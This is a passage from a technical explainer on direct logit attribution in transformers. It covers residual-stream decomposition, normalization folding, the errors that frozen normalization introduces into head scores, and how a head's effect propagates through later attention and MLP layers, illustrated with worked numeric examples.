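# Attributing a model's output to attention heads along a task direction: the linear decomposition and its errors

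## Attention heads, the residual stream and task directions

Direct logit attribution is a technique for explaining the output of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It scores each attention head, one of the model's many small parallel components, by how far that head pushed the output towards one answer and away from another on a particular input. Computing the scores takes one run of the model and some linear algebra. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out the algorithms inside trained networks, use the scores to pick out the few heads that seem to matter for a task.

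Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, worked out the decomposition on toy transformers of at most two layers and plotted each head's "logit effect". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, applied it to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer OpenAI model, to find the heads that supply the missing name in an unfinished sentence. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary".

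### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 of them for GPT-2). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

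P(t) = exp(logit_t) / Σ_s exp(logit_s)

To get there, the model first looks up a vector for each input token, the embedding. In GPT-2 small this vector has 768 entries. A stack of layers then updates it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that treats every position separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there, so that after L layers the vector at a given position is

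x_L = x_0 + Σ_l (attn_l + mlp_l)

This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues call it a communication channel because it does no processing of its own and the layers exchange information only by reading from it and adding to it. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later addition cancels it.

The method relies on the final residual stream vector being a sum of known terms. Any linear function of that vector is therefore the sum of the function's values on those terms. Each token position has its own stream, and the model predicts the next word from the stream at the last position, so the relevant terms are the ones added there.

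### One vector per head

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 per layer and 144 in all. Each head first multiplies the stream vector at every position j by a value matrix to get a short value vector v_j (64 entries in GPT-2 small). It then averages these vectors using its attention weights A_j, which are positive, sum to one, and determine how much the current position draws from itself and each earlier position. This weighted average is the head's result vector, r_h = Σ_j A_j v_j. Finally, an output matrix maps the result vector back to the full width of the stream.

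Textbooks usually describe that last step for the whole layer at once. They stack the result vectors of all the heads into one long vector and multiply it by one output matrix W_O, and in this form it looks as if the heads get mixed together. They don't. Cut W_O into blocks of columns, one block per head, and the product separates:

W_O [r_1; r_2; … ; r_H] = W_O^1 r_1 + W_O^2 r_2 + … + W_O^H r_H

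Each term on the right, o_h = W_O^h r_h, is a head output, the full-width vector that head h adds to the residual stream. The two sides are exactly equal. Elhage and colleagues point out that programmers prefer the stacked form because one large multiplication runs faster than twelve small ones. In GPT-2 small the 768 × 768 matrix splits into twelve blocks of 768 × 64, so each head can write only to a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional stream. If the layer has an output bias, the sum includes it as a separate constant vector that belongs to no head.

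The residual stream is a linear function of the head outputs, but these depend nonlinearly on the text because the attention weights come out of a softmax and depend on the input in a complicated way. The decomposition takes the vectors o_h as the model computed them on one input and does not explain how the model arrived at them.

### A logit difference is a projection

The model's last weight matrix, the unembedding matrix W_U, holds one vector u_t for each token t in the vocabulary. The logit of t is the dot product z · u_t, where z is the final stream vector after the last normalization step. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the logits as a sum over all heads, all MLPs and the embedding, ignoring normalization. A head's direct logit attribution for token t is its term in that sum, o_h · u_t.

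A single logit makes a poor yardstick, though. Softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits at once, so a head that raises every logit by 5 changes no probability at all and would still get a score of 5. Taking the difference between two logits removes the problem. The derivation, which Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, set out in this form, is short. The log-probability of a token is its logit minus a constant C that all tokens share:

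log P(t) = z · u_t − C, where C = log Σ_s exp(z · u_s)

Subtract the same expression for a second token s, and C cancels:

log P(t) − log P(s) = z · (u_t − u_s)

The left side is the log-odds between the two tokens, the logarithm of how many times more likely t is than s. The right side is a dot product with a vector that is the same for every input. Each log-probability is a nonlinear function of z, because C involves the whole vocabulary, but the difference between two log-probabilities is exactly linear in z.

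When t is the right answer and s a wrong one, this difference is the margin, m. A margin of 1 makes the right answer about 2.7 times as likely as the wrong one, and a margin of 3 makes it about 20 times as likely. The vector u_t − u_s is the simplest example of a task direction w, a direction in the residual stream that represents the task. "Projection" means the dot product with w, without dividing by the length of w, so the result stays in units of logits. Researchers can also choose w differently, for example by training a classifier on the model's internal vectors, but a projection onto such a direction is not a difference of logits.

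A dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them. A head can therefore write a large vector and still score zero if that vector is perpendicular to w, while a small vector that lines up with w changes the margin.

The smallest trained example is in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025). The model has one layer, two heads, no MLPs and no normalization, so its logits are the sum of what the heads and the embeddings contribute. Adhikari trained it on a symbolic version of the missing-name task with six names. Each prompt contains two of the names, one of them twice, and the model has to output the one that appears once. The model reached perfect accuracy. Adhikari then projected each head's output onto the directions for the correct name, the incorrect name, their sum and their difference.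 The first head's output lay closest to the sum and the second head's closest to the difference, although the second head's output also had some component along the sum.

A vector along the sum raises both names by about the same amount, so it adds almost nothing to the margin between them. The first head still lifts the two names in the prompt above the four that are absent, but the margin doesn't measure this. A score near zero along w means only that the head did little to choose between these two tokens.

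### What normalization leaves linear

Modern transformers normalize the stream vector each time a layer reads from it, and once more before the unembedding matrix. There are two common versions. LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced to speed up training, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain g and a learned bias b:

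LayerNorm(x) = g ⊙ (x − μ) / σ + b

μ = (1/d) Σ_i x_i and σ = √( (1/d) Σ_i (x_i − μ)² + ε )

Here d is the width of the stream, ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little, and dropped it. Their RMSNorm divides by the root mean square instead:

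RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / σ, where σ = √( (1/d) Σ_i x_i² )

LayerNorm and RMSNorm agree when the entries of their input x average to zero. GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, while the open model families Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 use RMSNorm.

Most of this machinery doesn't interfere with the method, because it consists of fixed linear operations that an analyst can fold into the neighbouring weights by multiplying them in once. Subtracting the mean removes the vector's component along (1, 1, …, 1), which is the same projection for every input. Guo, Yue and colleagues (2026) proved in *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* that one can move this step into the preceding weight matrices by shifting each column so that its entries sum to zero. This also works with residual additions, because centring every branch centres their sum. RMSNorm then computes exactly what LayerNorm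 did before. The converted networks gave the same predictions and ran 2% to 12% faster.

The learned gain rescales the entries of the stream vector, which has the same effect as rescaling the entries of the unembedding vectors. The learned bias adds a constant to each logit. For the margin, everything that folds ends up in two fixed quantities:

m = (w · x_L) / σ + c

w = centre( g ⊙ (u_t − u_s) ) and c = b · (u_t − u_s)

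where "centre" subtracts the mean of the entries (for RMSNorm, leave that step out and set c to zero). Strictly speaking, then, the task direction for a pair of tokens is the difference of their unembedding vectors after folding.

The remaining step, division by σ, cannot be folded into adjacent layers. The scale σ depends on the entire stream vector, including the output of every head, so it varies across positions and inputs. Doubling x also doubles σ, which leaves the normalized vector unchanged (apart from the effect of the tiny ε), whereas a linear map would double its output. Elhage and colleagues contrast this with batch normalization, an older method that can be folded completely because it uses fixed averages after training. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) likewise note in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that centring, gain and bias can be folded into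 adjacent layers, while the model has to redo the division on each run.

The usual way around this is frozen normalization: take the value of σ from the unmodified run and treat it as a constant. That gives each head its attribution score,

a_h = (w · o_h) / σ

All heads share the same σ on a given input, so dividing by it does not change their ranking by score. It does change the size of the scores, which matters when comparing a head across inputs.

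### Direct effect, total effect and ablation

An attribution score describes a run that has already happened. Changing a head is an experiment, and its result need not match the score, because a head's output reaches the logits by more than one route. A model with a single attention head followed by a single MLP is enough to see this. Leaving normalization out, its final stream vector is

x_1 = x_0 + o + MLP(x_0 + o)

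The head output o appears twice, as a separate term and inside the MLP. In a deep model, it also feeds into every later layer.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) borrow two terms from the theory of causation. The direct effect of changing a head is the change in output when every other component keeps its value from the original run, so only the head's own term in the final sum differs. The total effect is the change in output when the model recomputes everything downstream. They note that a head at an earlier token position has no direct effect on the prediction, because a later head must first move its result to the position where the prediction is made.

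Papers define a head's direct effect in different ways, which changes the numbers. McGrath and colleagues hold σ fixed, so deleting a head has a direct effect of exactly −a_h. Baroni and colleagues subtract the head's output from the final stream vector and run the final normalization again. Under their definition, the attribution score only approximates the direct effect, and the difference is the error caused by normalization. The second definition is more useful for judging the score because it allows the score to be wrong.

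Ablation means knocking out a component, and researchers do it in three ways. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with a vector of zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary and that later layers may rely on the head's average output as a kind of constant, so deleting it could disturb them for reasons unrelated to the task. They prefer mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average output over a reference set of inputs. Resample ablation substitutes the head's output on one other input. This keeps the replacement realistic but makes single results noisy, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts.

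The choice changes what the score predicts. With σ frozen, replacing o_h by some other vector o′ shifts the margin directly by

w · (o′ − o_h) / σ

which is the replacement's score minus the original's. Take a head that scores +1 on the current prompt and +0.8 on average over the reference set. Zero ablation should cost 1 logit and mean ablation only 0.2, because most of what the head adds is the same on every prompt. If the resampled prompt happens to be one where the head scored −1 along the same direction, the loss is 2. So it makes little sense to ask how much a head matters without also asking what takes its place.

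A gentler intervention is to rescale the head. Multiply its output by a head gain of 1 + β. Then β = 0 leaves the model alone, β = −1 is zero ablation and β = 1 doubles the head, with every setting in between available too. The masks that some researchers place over heads to find out which ones a model can do without are a special case, as Ferrando and colleagues observe, since masking a head amounts to zero ablation. Mean and resample ablation generally do not fit this pattern, because they change the direction of the head's vector as well as its length. For a gain, the direct prediction with frozen normalization is as simple as it could be:

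change in m = β a_h

### A head that scores +1

Suppose that on the sentence about Mary and John, the model gives "Mary" a logit 3 higher than "John", and one head has an attribution score of +1. That head contributes 1 logit of the margin, and the other terms in the sum contribute 2. By the formula, removing the head should reduce the margin to 2, lowering the odds in favour of "Mary" from about 20 to 1 to about 7 to 1. Doubling the head's output should raise the margin to 4, or odds of about 55 to 1.

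Both predictions assume that σ keeps its old value and that no later component responds to the change. In an ordinary transformer neither assumption is strictly true, since o_h is part of the vector that σ is computed from and part of the input to every later layer. A later head might make up the missing logit, in which case the margin stays near 3 and the removed head looks irrelevant. Or later layers might have been using the head's output to raise the margin further, in which case the margin falls by more than 1. A head in the last layer has at most one MLP after it, which limits the error from later components, while a head in the first layer of GPT-2 small is followed by twelve MLPs and eleven more layers of attention.

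## The exact sum and the effect of the final normalization

The assumption that σ keeps its old value is the easier of the two to check, because the error it causes has an exact formula. If no later layer uses a head's output, four numbers from the unmodified run determine how rescaling the head changes the margin: the margin, the head's score, the length of the head's output relative to that of the stream, and the angle between that output and the stream.

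Let r denote the final stream vector at the position where the model makes its prediction, and ρ the scale that the final normalization divides it by. This ρ is the σ of the earlier formulas, renamed because every other normalization in the model has its own scale. For LayerNorm, r and the vectors that sum to it are centred, which doesn't change their projections onto w because w is already centred.

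### Why the scores add up

The vector r is a sum of components c_1, c_2, …, c_n: the embedding, every head output, every MLP output, and any constant vectors from output biases. Projecting the sum onto w and dividing by ρ gives the margin:

m = (w·c_1 + w·c_2 + … + w·c_n) / ρ + b₀

b₀ is the bias constant c from the earlier formula. To keep the formulas short, m denotes the margin without b₀ from here on.

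Head h's term in this sum is its attribution score, a_h = (w·o_h)/ρ. The scores add up exactly because ρ is a single number on any one input, so dividing the sum by ρ is the same as dividing each term by it. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, recovered the margins of two models with three to four billion parameters this way, to within 0.05 logits on average. They call the sum an accounting identity. A network with random weights would satisfy it too, so a correct total confirms that the analyst's code is correct but doesn't show what would happen if a head changed.

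The same arithmetic works at any level of detail. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, adds up the contributions of the embedding and of whole attention and MLP layers to get the forbidden word's final logit. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, split each head's output by source token, which is possible because o_h is a weighted sum over token positions. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) instead splits w into a weighted sum of learned feature directions plus a remainder, so each component's score becomes a sum of one term per feature and one for the remainder. These splits are all exact because a dot product is linear in both of its vectors.

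### Rescaling a head that only the normalization reads

*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) freezes the normalization with a single instruction that makes the software treat the scale as a constant when it computes gradients. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that the modified layer is linear and its output is unchanged. The frozen model therefore matches the real one exactly on the run being analyzed, but the two differ as soon as anything in the stream changes.

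To see how far apart, take a head whose output goes to the final normalization and nowhere else. Heads in the last layer of the Pythia models, an open family of language models, are like this. In Pythia the attention and the MLP of a layer read the same input side by side, so no MLP follows the last heads. (In GPT-2 the last MLP does read them, and what follows covers only the part of their effect that bypasses it.)

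Multiply the head's output by 1 + β. The stream becomes r + βo_h, and its projection onto w becomes w·r + β w·o_h, which is ρ(m + βa_h). The model now divides this by a new scale ρ(β):

m(β) = (m + β a_h) · ρ / ρ(β)

The scale is the length of the stream divided by √d, if one ignores the tiny constant ε, so ρ(β)² is proportional to |r + βo_h|². The ratio of the two scales is therefore

ρ / ρ(β) = |r| / √( |r|² + 2β r·o_h + β² |o_h|² )

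With frozen normalization this ratio would be 1, and the change in the margin would be βa_h. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived the same law for swapping a head's output for another vector, and arranged it in a way that shows where the error comes from:

m(β) − m = ( ρ/ρ(β) − 1 ) m + ( ρ/ρ(β) ) β a_h

The second term is the predicted change, somewhat stretched or shrunk. The first term rescales the whole existing margin, including everything that the other components wrote. It grows with m and does not depend on the head's score. Rushing and Nanda give the example of a scale that shrinks by a factor of 1.02 when the gap between two tokens is 10 logits. The gap then grows by 0.2 logits, although the other components' outputs have not changed. They say that in many models a direct effect of more than 1 already counts as significant, so 0.2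 is not negligible.

Whether the first term helps or hurts depends on whether the change makes the stream longer or shorter. Removing a head shortens the stream when 2 r·o_h is greater than |o_h|². This is usually true because r contains o_h, so r·o_h equals |o_h|² plus the overlap between the head's output and the rest of the stream. The condition fails only if the head's output points quite strongly against the rest. Rushing and Nanda's intuition is that components tend to agree, especially when a head strongly favours the right token and other components do too. Removing such a head lowers ρ, which amplifies the remaining margin and offsets part of the loss (by their rough estimate, around 30% of the head's direct effect).

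### The slope at the head's normal strength

For a very small change in gain, only the derivative at β = 0 matters. Differentiating m(β) gives

slope_h = a_h − m (r·o_h) / |r|²

The head's share of the stream is k_h = (r·o_h)/|r|². The shares of all components sum to 1 because the components sum to r, though individual shares can be negative. In terms of k_h, the slope is a_h − k_h m, so scaling a head up slightly raises a positive margin only if the head's share of the margin exceeds its share of the stream. A head that supplies a tenth of a positive margin and a fifth of the stream has a positive score, but weakening it slightly would raise the margin.

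A geometric picture may make this less surprising. Since ρ is |r|/√d, the margin is

m = √d · (w·r) / |r| = √d · |w| · cos θ

where θ is the angle between w and r. The final normalization puts every stream vector on a sphere of the same radius, and only its direction survives. A head can therefore raise the margin only by turning r towards w. If its output lies mostly along r, turning it up mostly makes r longer, and the normalization undoes that.

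### A worked example

Suppose the head with a score of +1 is in a model whose margin is 3, with |r|² = 100, |o_h|² = 16 and r·o_h = 20. The head's share of the stream is 20/100 = 0.2, so the slope is 1 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4, less than half the score.

Removing the head changes the squared length of the stream to 100 − 40 + 16 = 76. With the scale frozen, the predicted margin is 2. The new scale multiplies this by 10/√76 ≈ 1.147, so the actual margin is 2.29, a fall of 0.71. Doubling the head changes the squared length to 100 + 40 + 16 = 156. The frozen prediction is now 4 and the multiplier is 10/√156 ≈ 0.801, so the actual margin is 3.20, a gain of only 0.20. The next table repeats the calculation for a head with the same length and angle to the stream but a score of 0.5.

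| | Predicted, a_h = 1 | Actual, a_h = 1 | Predicted, a_h = 0.5 | Actual, a_h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at β = 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.5 | −0.10 |
| Removal (β = −1) | −1 | −0.71 | −0.5 | −0.13 |
| Doubling (β = 1) | +1 | +0.20 | +0.5 | −0.20 |

The prediction is better for removal than for doubling, and for the head that scores 0.5 the predicted effect of doubling has the wrong sign. Removing or doubling that head lowers the margin, which is highest, at 3.01, when the head's gain is about 0.74. An experimenter would therefore conclude that the head raises the margin if they only removed it, but that it lowers the margin if they only doubled it.

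The linear prediction fails under strong amplification. For the head that scores 1, the predicted margin keeps growing by 1 for every unit of β. The actual margin peaks at 3.21, when the gain is about 2.4, and then falls towards 2.5, the margin the model would have if the head's output were the only thing in the stream.

The example exaggerates the effect of normalization a little. Its head is 40% as long as the stream, and removing it shortens the stream by 13%, whereas Rushing and Nanda found about 5% when they removed one last-layer head in Pythia-160M. If the stream shortens by 5%, removing a head that scores 1 lowers a margin of 3 by 0.89, which is close to the prediction. But the amplification acts on the whole surviving margin, so the prediction is much less accurate for a head that scores 0.1. With the same shortening, removing that head raises the margin by 0.05 instead of lowering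 it by 0.1. For small scores, even a modest change in ρ can reverse the sign of the effect. Averaged over the heads of GPT-2 small, the gap between the score and the effect of removal with the normalization recomputed is 49% of the effect's average size, according to Baroni and colleagues.

An experimenter can make the prediction exact by freezing ρ in the modified run as well. Rushing and Nanda suggest this as one way to keep an ablation from pushing the model too far from its ordinary states. A frozen ablation measures what the head wrote towards the answer. To find what the deployed model would output without the head, the experimenter has to let ρ change, because the deployed model does not freeze it.

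### The slopes sum to zero

Adding up the slopes of all components, embedding and MLPs included, gives

Σ slope_i = Σ a_i − m Σ k_i = m − m = 0

Although the scores sum to the margin, the slopes sum to zero. In the example, everything other than the head has a score of 2 and a share of 0.8, so its slope is 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, which cancels the head's slope of 0.4.

The reason is that the output doesn't depend on the length of r. Scaling every component up by 1% makes r 1% longer without changing its direction, so the margin stays the same. For small changes, the effect of scaling all the components together is the sum of their separate effects, so that sum must be zero. So if some components have positive slopes, others must have negative ones, even if every component writes towards the right answer.

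The constant ε makes the result slightly inexact. Ali and colleagues proved that a LayerNorm preserves only the fraction ε/(ε + variance) of the total. With ε = 0.00001 and a variance of 1, the slopes would sum to about a hundred-thousandth of the margin. Their proof is for gradient × input, an older attribution method that multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. When applied to head outputs, this method gives exactly the slopes.

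The gradient is w with its component along r removed, divided by ρ. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) checks this form against automatic differentiation for RMSNorm and notes that the exact gradient is useless for a test researchers sometimes run, in which they delete a direction from a model's internal vector to see whether the behaviour goes away. The vector has no component along the exact gradient, so deleting that direction removes nothing.

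Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, measured how much the difference matters in VideoMamba, a video classifier. It is a state-space model, which passes information along the sequence through a running state instead of attention, but it has a residual stream and a final normalization like a transformer's. The part of w that lies along the stream was 32–44% as long as w itself. Summed over the model's blocks, the slopes recovered only 24–35% of what the plain scores add up to. (The embedding that starts the stream is a component too, so the slopes of the blocks alone need not cancel.)

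They also point out that a slope describes infinitesimal changes, while the median block moves the stream by 24% of its length and the first block by 97%. They therefore average the gradient along the path from the stream before a block to the stream after it. This assigns each block exactly the change in the normalized output when the block wrote to the stream, and these changes again add up to the total change. They are the differences between successive readings of the logit lens, which Chlenski and colleagues describe as applying the final normalization and the task direction to the stream at an intermediate depth.

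So the exact total is not a special advantage of the attribution scores, since other ways of dividing up the margin also have it. The path method's drawback is that its result depends on the order in which components write. The head in the worked example gets 0.71 of the 3 logits if it writes last, but 2.5 if it writes first, into an empty stream. A model's blocks have a fixed order, but the heads within a layer write simultaneously, so any order among them would be arbitrary.

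### Which numbers make better explanations

Two sets of experiments compared frozen and unfrozen attributions, and their results seem to disagree. Ali and colleagues scored the inputs of transformers on nine classification datasets, then revealed the inputs one at a time, from highest score to lowest. If the scores are good, the model's confidence in the right class should rise quickly. Freezing the normalization scales improved the result on all nine datasets. On one set of film reviews, the area under the confidence curve rose from 0.847 to 0.907.

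Trędowicz and colleagues ran a similar test, restoring or deleting parts of a video in order of their scores. The frozen direction did worse here. On Kinetics-400, a collection of clips of human actions, their combined measure over space and time was 0.414 with the frozen direction, 0.439 with the slope and 0.452 with the path average. On a second dataset the order was the same but the differences were smaller (0.373, 0.384 and 0.390), and when they ranked only whole frames of that dataset, the frozen direction was slightly ahead.

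The likely explanation is that the two groups changed different things. Ali and colleagues worked with gradients that run back through every normalization in the network. Each normalization removes nearly all of the total, so leaving them unfrozen causes large errors by the time the gradient reaches the input. Trędowicz and colleagues changed only how they handled the final normalization, the only one that matters for an attribution score. Their comparison is therefore closer to this case, and it modestly favours correcting for ρ. But they scored patches of video in a model without attention heads, so their result is weak evidence about heads in a language model.

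### Rankings on one input

Researchers often care more about which heads rank highest than about the size of their scores. All heads share one ρ on a given input, so dividing by it doesn't change their ranking and can be skipped. When a model generates several tokens, Gema and colleagues point out that skipping the division preserves the ranking only within each step, because the final scale varies between steps.

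The correction k_h m is different for every head, so it can change the order. Suppose head A is the head in the worked example, with a score of 1 and a share of 0.2, and head B has the same length and a score of 0.6 but is perpendicular to r, so its share is zero. A has the higher score, but B has the higher slope, 0.6 compared with 0.4. Removing B lowers m by 0.77, compared with 0.71 for A, and doubling B raises it by 0.34, compared with 0.20 for A, so B has the larger effect in each case. In general, ranking by slope instead of score reverses the order of two heads when the gap between their scores is smaller than m times the gap between their shares. Heads with nearly equal scores are therefore easily reordered on prompts where the model is confident, while the two rankings are identical on a prompt where the two answers are tied.

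Omitting the learned gain is riskier than omitting ρ. The gain is part of w, so leaving it out changes the direction of w and can reorder the heads even without any correction term. Gema and colleagues define a score that uses the raw unembedding vector, without the gain or the scale, and treat this as an approximation. To check it, they used a version with a learned linear correction for each layer. In Gemma-3-27B, that version placed most of the high-scoring heads in the same band of late layers.

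### When the correction is small

The slope equals the score when the head's output is perpendicular to r or when the margin is zero, and the correction is small near either condition. For the score to predict the effect of removing or doubling a head, the head's output must also be short compared with the stream. Head B's slope is exactly its score, but its output is 40% as long as r, so removing or doubling it lengthens the stream by about 8% and scales the whole margin down. If B's output were a tenth as long as r and its score were the same, removing it would lower the margin by 0.61 and doubling it would raise the margin by 0.58, both close to the predicted 0.6. Similarly, at a margin of zero, the first term in Rushing and Nanda's formula disappears, but the second is still off by the ratio of the scales.

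A head's slope is a dot product with the direction w, so a tiny change to w can alter the slope a great deal. This weakens a more general argument for freezing, which relies on the length of the direction. *Observable Propagation* (2023) derives the gradient of LayerNorm and observes that removing the component along the stream leaves the length of the direction almost unchanged, so that w divided by a constant scale approximates the gradient well. The observation about length is usually right for language models, because the removed component has length |m|/√d, which is small when the stream is wide.

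The worked example shows this if the stream has 768 entries and w has length 2. The component of w along r then has length 3/√768 ≈ 0.11, and removing it shortens w by only 0.15%, but the head's slope still falls from 1 to 0.4. In a space with this many dimensions, the head's output is already nearly perpendicular to w (about 87 degrees in the example), so the score comes from a slight overlap, and the head's overlap with r is much larger. The width of the stream does not appear in the correction k_h m. Checking whether freezing is safe for a particular head requires computing that head's share of the stream, which takes one more dot product.

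### Averages over many inputs

Most published head scores are averages over a set of prompts, where ρ no longer cancels when heads are compared. Suppose head A scores 1 on a first prompt and 0.2 on a second, while head B scores 0.2 and 0.6. A has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.4. If ρ is 1 on the first prompt and 4 on the second, the undivided projections w·o_h are 1 and 0.8 for A, and 0.2 and 2.4 for B, so B now has the higher average, 1.3 against 0.9. Averaging undivided projections gives more weight to inputs on which the stream has a large norm. Gema and colleagues pool their scores over prompts and steps in this way. Dividing by each input's own ρ before averaging removes this weighting and keeps the average in logits.

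The correction term can remain after averaging over prompts. Researchers commonly keep only the prompts that the model answers correctly, which makes m positive on all of them. A head that tends to point along the stream then has a score above its slope on every prompt, and adding more prompts does not reduce the error. If the margins vary in sign, the errors can cancel. For example, a head might add 0.5 to the margin of "Mary" over "John" on every prompt and have a share of 0.2. Its slope is −0.1 when the margin is 3 and 1.1 when the margin is −3. Over an equal mix of these prompts, the average slope is 0.5, the same as the average score, although the score is wrong by 0.6 on each prompt.

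## What a head changes through later layers

If no later layer uses a head's output, the final normalization is the only source of error. But most heads have layers after them, and a head's effect through those layers can matter more than its own term in the sum. For example, a head's output at an earlier token position always scores zero, but removing it may take away the fact the answer depends on.

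### The total slope

Multiply head h's output by 1 + β and let the model recompute everything after it. Keep only ρ, the scale of the final normalization, at its original value, so that the error it causes doesn't mix with the others. The final stream vector r then changes at the rate

dr/dβ = o_h + Σ_j dc_j/dβ

where the sum runs over the components c_j that come after the head. Projecting onto w and dividing by ρ gives the total slope of the margin:

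T_h = a_h + Σ_j da_j/dβ

The direct part is the attribution score, and each later component adds the rate at which its own score changes as the head gets stronger. Take a head with a score of +1. If turning it up raises a later head's score by 0.5 per unit of gain and lowers a later MLP's score by 0.3, the total slope is 1.2. (To let ρ vary too, replace w by w without its component along r, as in the slope for the final normalization.)

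Nobody has to rescale the heads one at a time to find these numbers. By the chain rule,

T_h = g_h · o_h, where g_h = ∂m/∂o_h

and backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives g_h for every head in one backward pass. If the gain applies to the head at every token position, the dot products for all positions add up.

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) expresses the gradient as a sum over paths. Each path passes through some of the later layers and skips the others along the residual stream. The path that skips them all is the direct effect, and it is the only path the score covers. In GPT-2 small, a first-layer head is followed by 23 attention and MLP blocks, which give 2²³ paths, or about 8.4 million.

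T_h is exact for tiny changes in a head's gain. Whether it also predicts the effect of removing the head depends on the later layers, because only some of them respond in proportion to the head's output.

### Values that later heads pass on

The simplest case is a later head that copies what an earlier one wrote. Suppose head h writes o_h at position j, and a later head k attends to that position with weight A_j. With W_V and W_O for head k's value and output matrices and σ_j for its normalization scale at position j, its output at the last position contains the term

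(A_j / σ_j) W_O W_V o_h

If the weight A_j is 0.5 and the full vector would score 2 at the last position, the earlier head adds 1 to the margin by this route.

With A_j and σ_j fixed, the term is proportional to o_h, so removing head h lowers the margin by 1 logit and doubling its output raises it by 1. In a model without MLPs, if all attention patterns and normalization scales are frozen, every path is linear in the gain of a single head, and T_h predicts the effect of any rescaling of that head exactly. In the real model, σ_j depends on o_h for the same reason that ρ does, and the attention weights can depend on o_h too.

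### Attention patterns that shift

An attention head computes its weights from queries and keys. It multiplies the stream vector at the current position by one matrix to get a query q, multiplies the vector at each position j by another to get a key k_j, and takes the scaled dot product s_j = q · k_j / √d_k, where d_k is the length of a key. A softmax over these attention scores gives the weights. (An attention score belongs to a pair of positions and has nothing to do with a head's attribution score.)

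An earlier head that writes into a key changes s_j linearly, as long as the normalization scale stays fixed. If it also writes into the query, s_j gains a term in β². In the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, heads in layers 7 and 8 act mainly by changing the queries of later name-moving heads, which then attend less to the repeated name.

The softmax is the bigger obstacle. Kramár and colleagues point out that when only one key varies, its attention weight is a sigmoid of its score, which is nearly flat at both ends. Suppose a name-moving head puts a weight of 0.99 on "Mary", and removing an earlier head lowers the attention score for "Mary" by 6. The sigmoid's slope at 0.99 is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, so the gradient predicts that the weight falls by 0.06, to 0.93. It actually falls to 0.20. If full attention to "Mary" adds 2 logits, the predicted loss is 0.12 logits and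 the true loss is 1.59.

The gradient can also overestimate the change. At a weight of 0.5 the slope is 0.25, so the same change of 6 gives a predicted fall of 1.5, although the weight can fall by at most 0.5.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how much of a typical effect runs through later attention patterns. They copied the whole stream vector at one position from one prompt into another and measured the change in the answer, then repeated this with every later attention pattern frozen. In six models of up to a billion parameters, 90% of the summed effect remained when the patterns were frozen. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025), which compares ways to remove heads, likewise reports similar results whether later heads recompute their attention weights or reuse the recorded ones.

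These results don't justify ignoring the attention patterns for a particular head. Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced whole stream vectors, which hold the output of every earlier component, and their sum includes vectors in late layers at the last position, which few attention layers follow. The share of the effect removed by freezing the patterns also depends on the intervention. It was 39% when they trained a direction to produce the second prompt's answer and copied only the part of the vector along that direction.

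### A neuron with a threshold

An MLP neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of its input, applies a nonlinear function, and writes a fixed vector scaled by the result. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(x − 1), which is x − 1 when x exceeds 1 and zero otherwise, and adds 5 units to the margin per unit of activation. One attention head supplies x = 1.4 and writes nothing along w.

The neuron's activation is 0.4, so it adds 2 to the margin. The decomposition attributes all of that to the MLP and gives the head a score of 0. But without the head, x is 0 and the neuron doesn't activate, so removing the head lowers the margin by 2.

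The gradient picks up the head's effect through the neuron but overestimates the effect of removing the head. Above the threshold, each unit of x adds 5 to the margin, so the margin's slope with respect to the head's gain is 5 × 1.4 = 7. The gradient therefore predicts that removing the head lowers the margin by 7, although the neuron contributes only 2. The error arises because the gradient assumes the same slope below the threshold, which lies at a gain of 1/1.4, or about 0.71, whereas reducing the gain below that point has no further effect. When the head's output is doubled, x rises to 2.8, the neuron's contribution rises to 9, and the margin grows by exactly the predicted 7.

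Most real models use smooth functions instead of ReLU. GPT-2 uses GELU, which rounds off ReLU's corner but still flattens out on one side, so the same kind of error occurs.

### Several heads at once

Now suppose two heads each add 0.7 to x. Removing either one leaves x at 0.7, below the threshold, and lowers the output by 2. Removing both also lowers it by 2. Adding the two single-head effects gives 4, twice the true effect of removing both, and adding the two slope-based estimates of 3.5 gives 7.

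A second-order expansion shows where such discrepancies come from. If each head h has its own gain 1 + β_h, then for small changes

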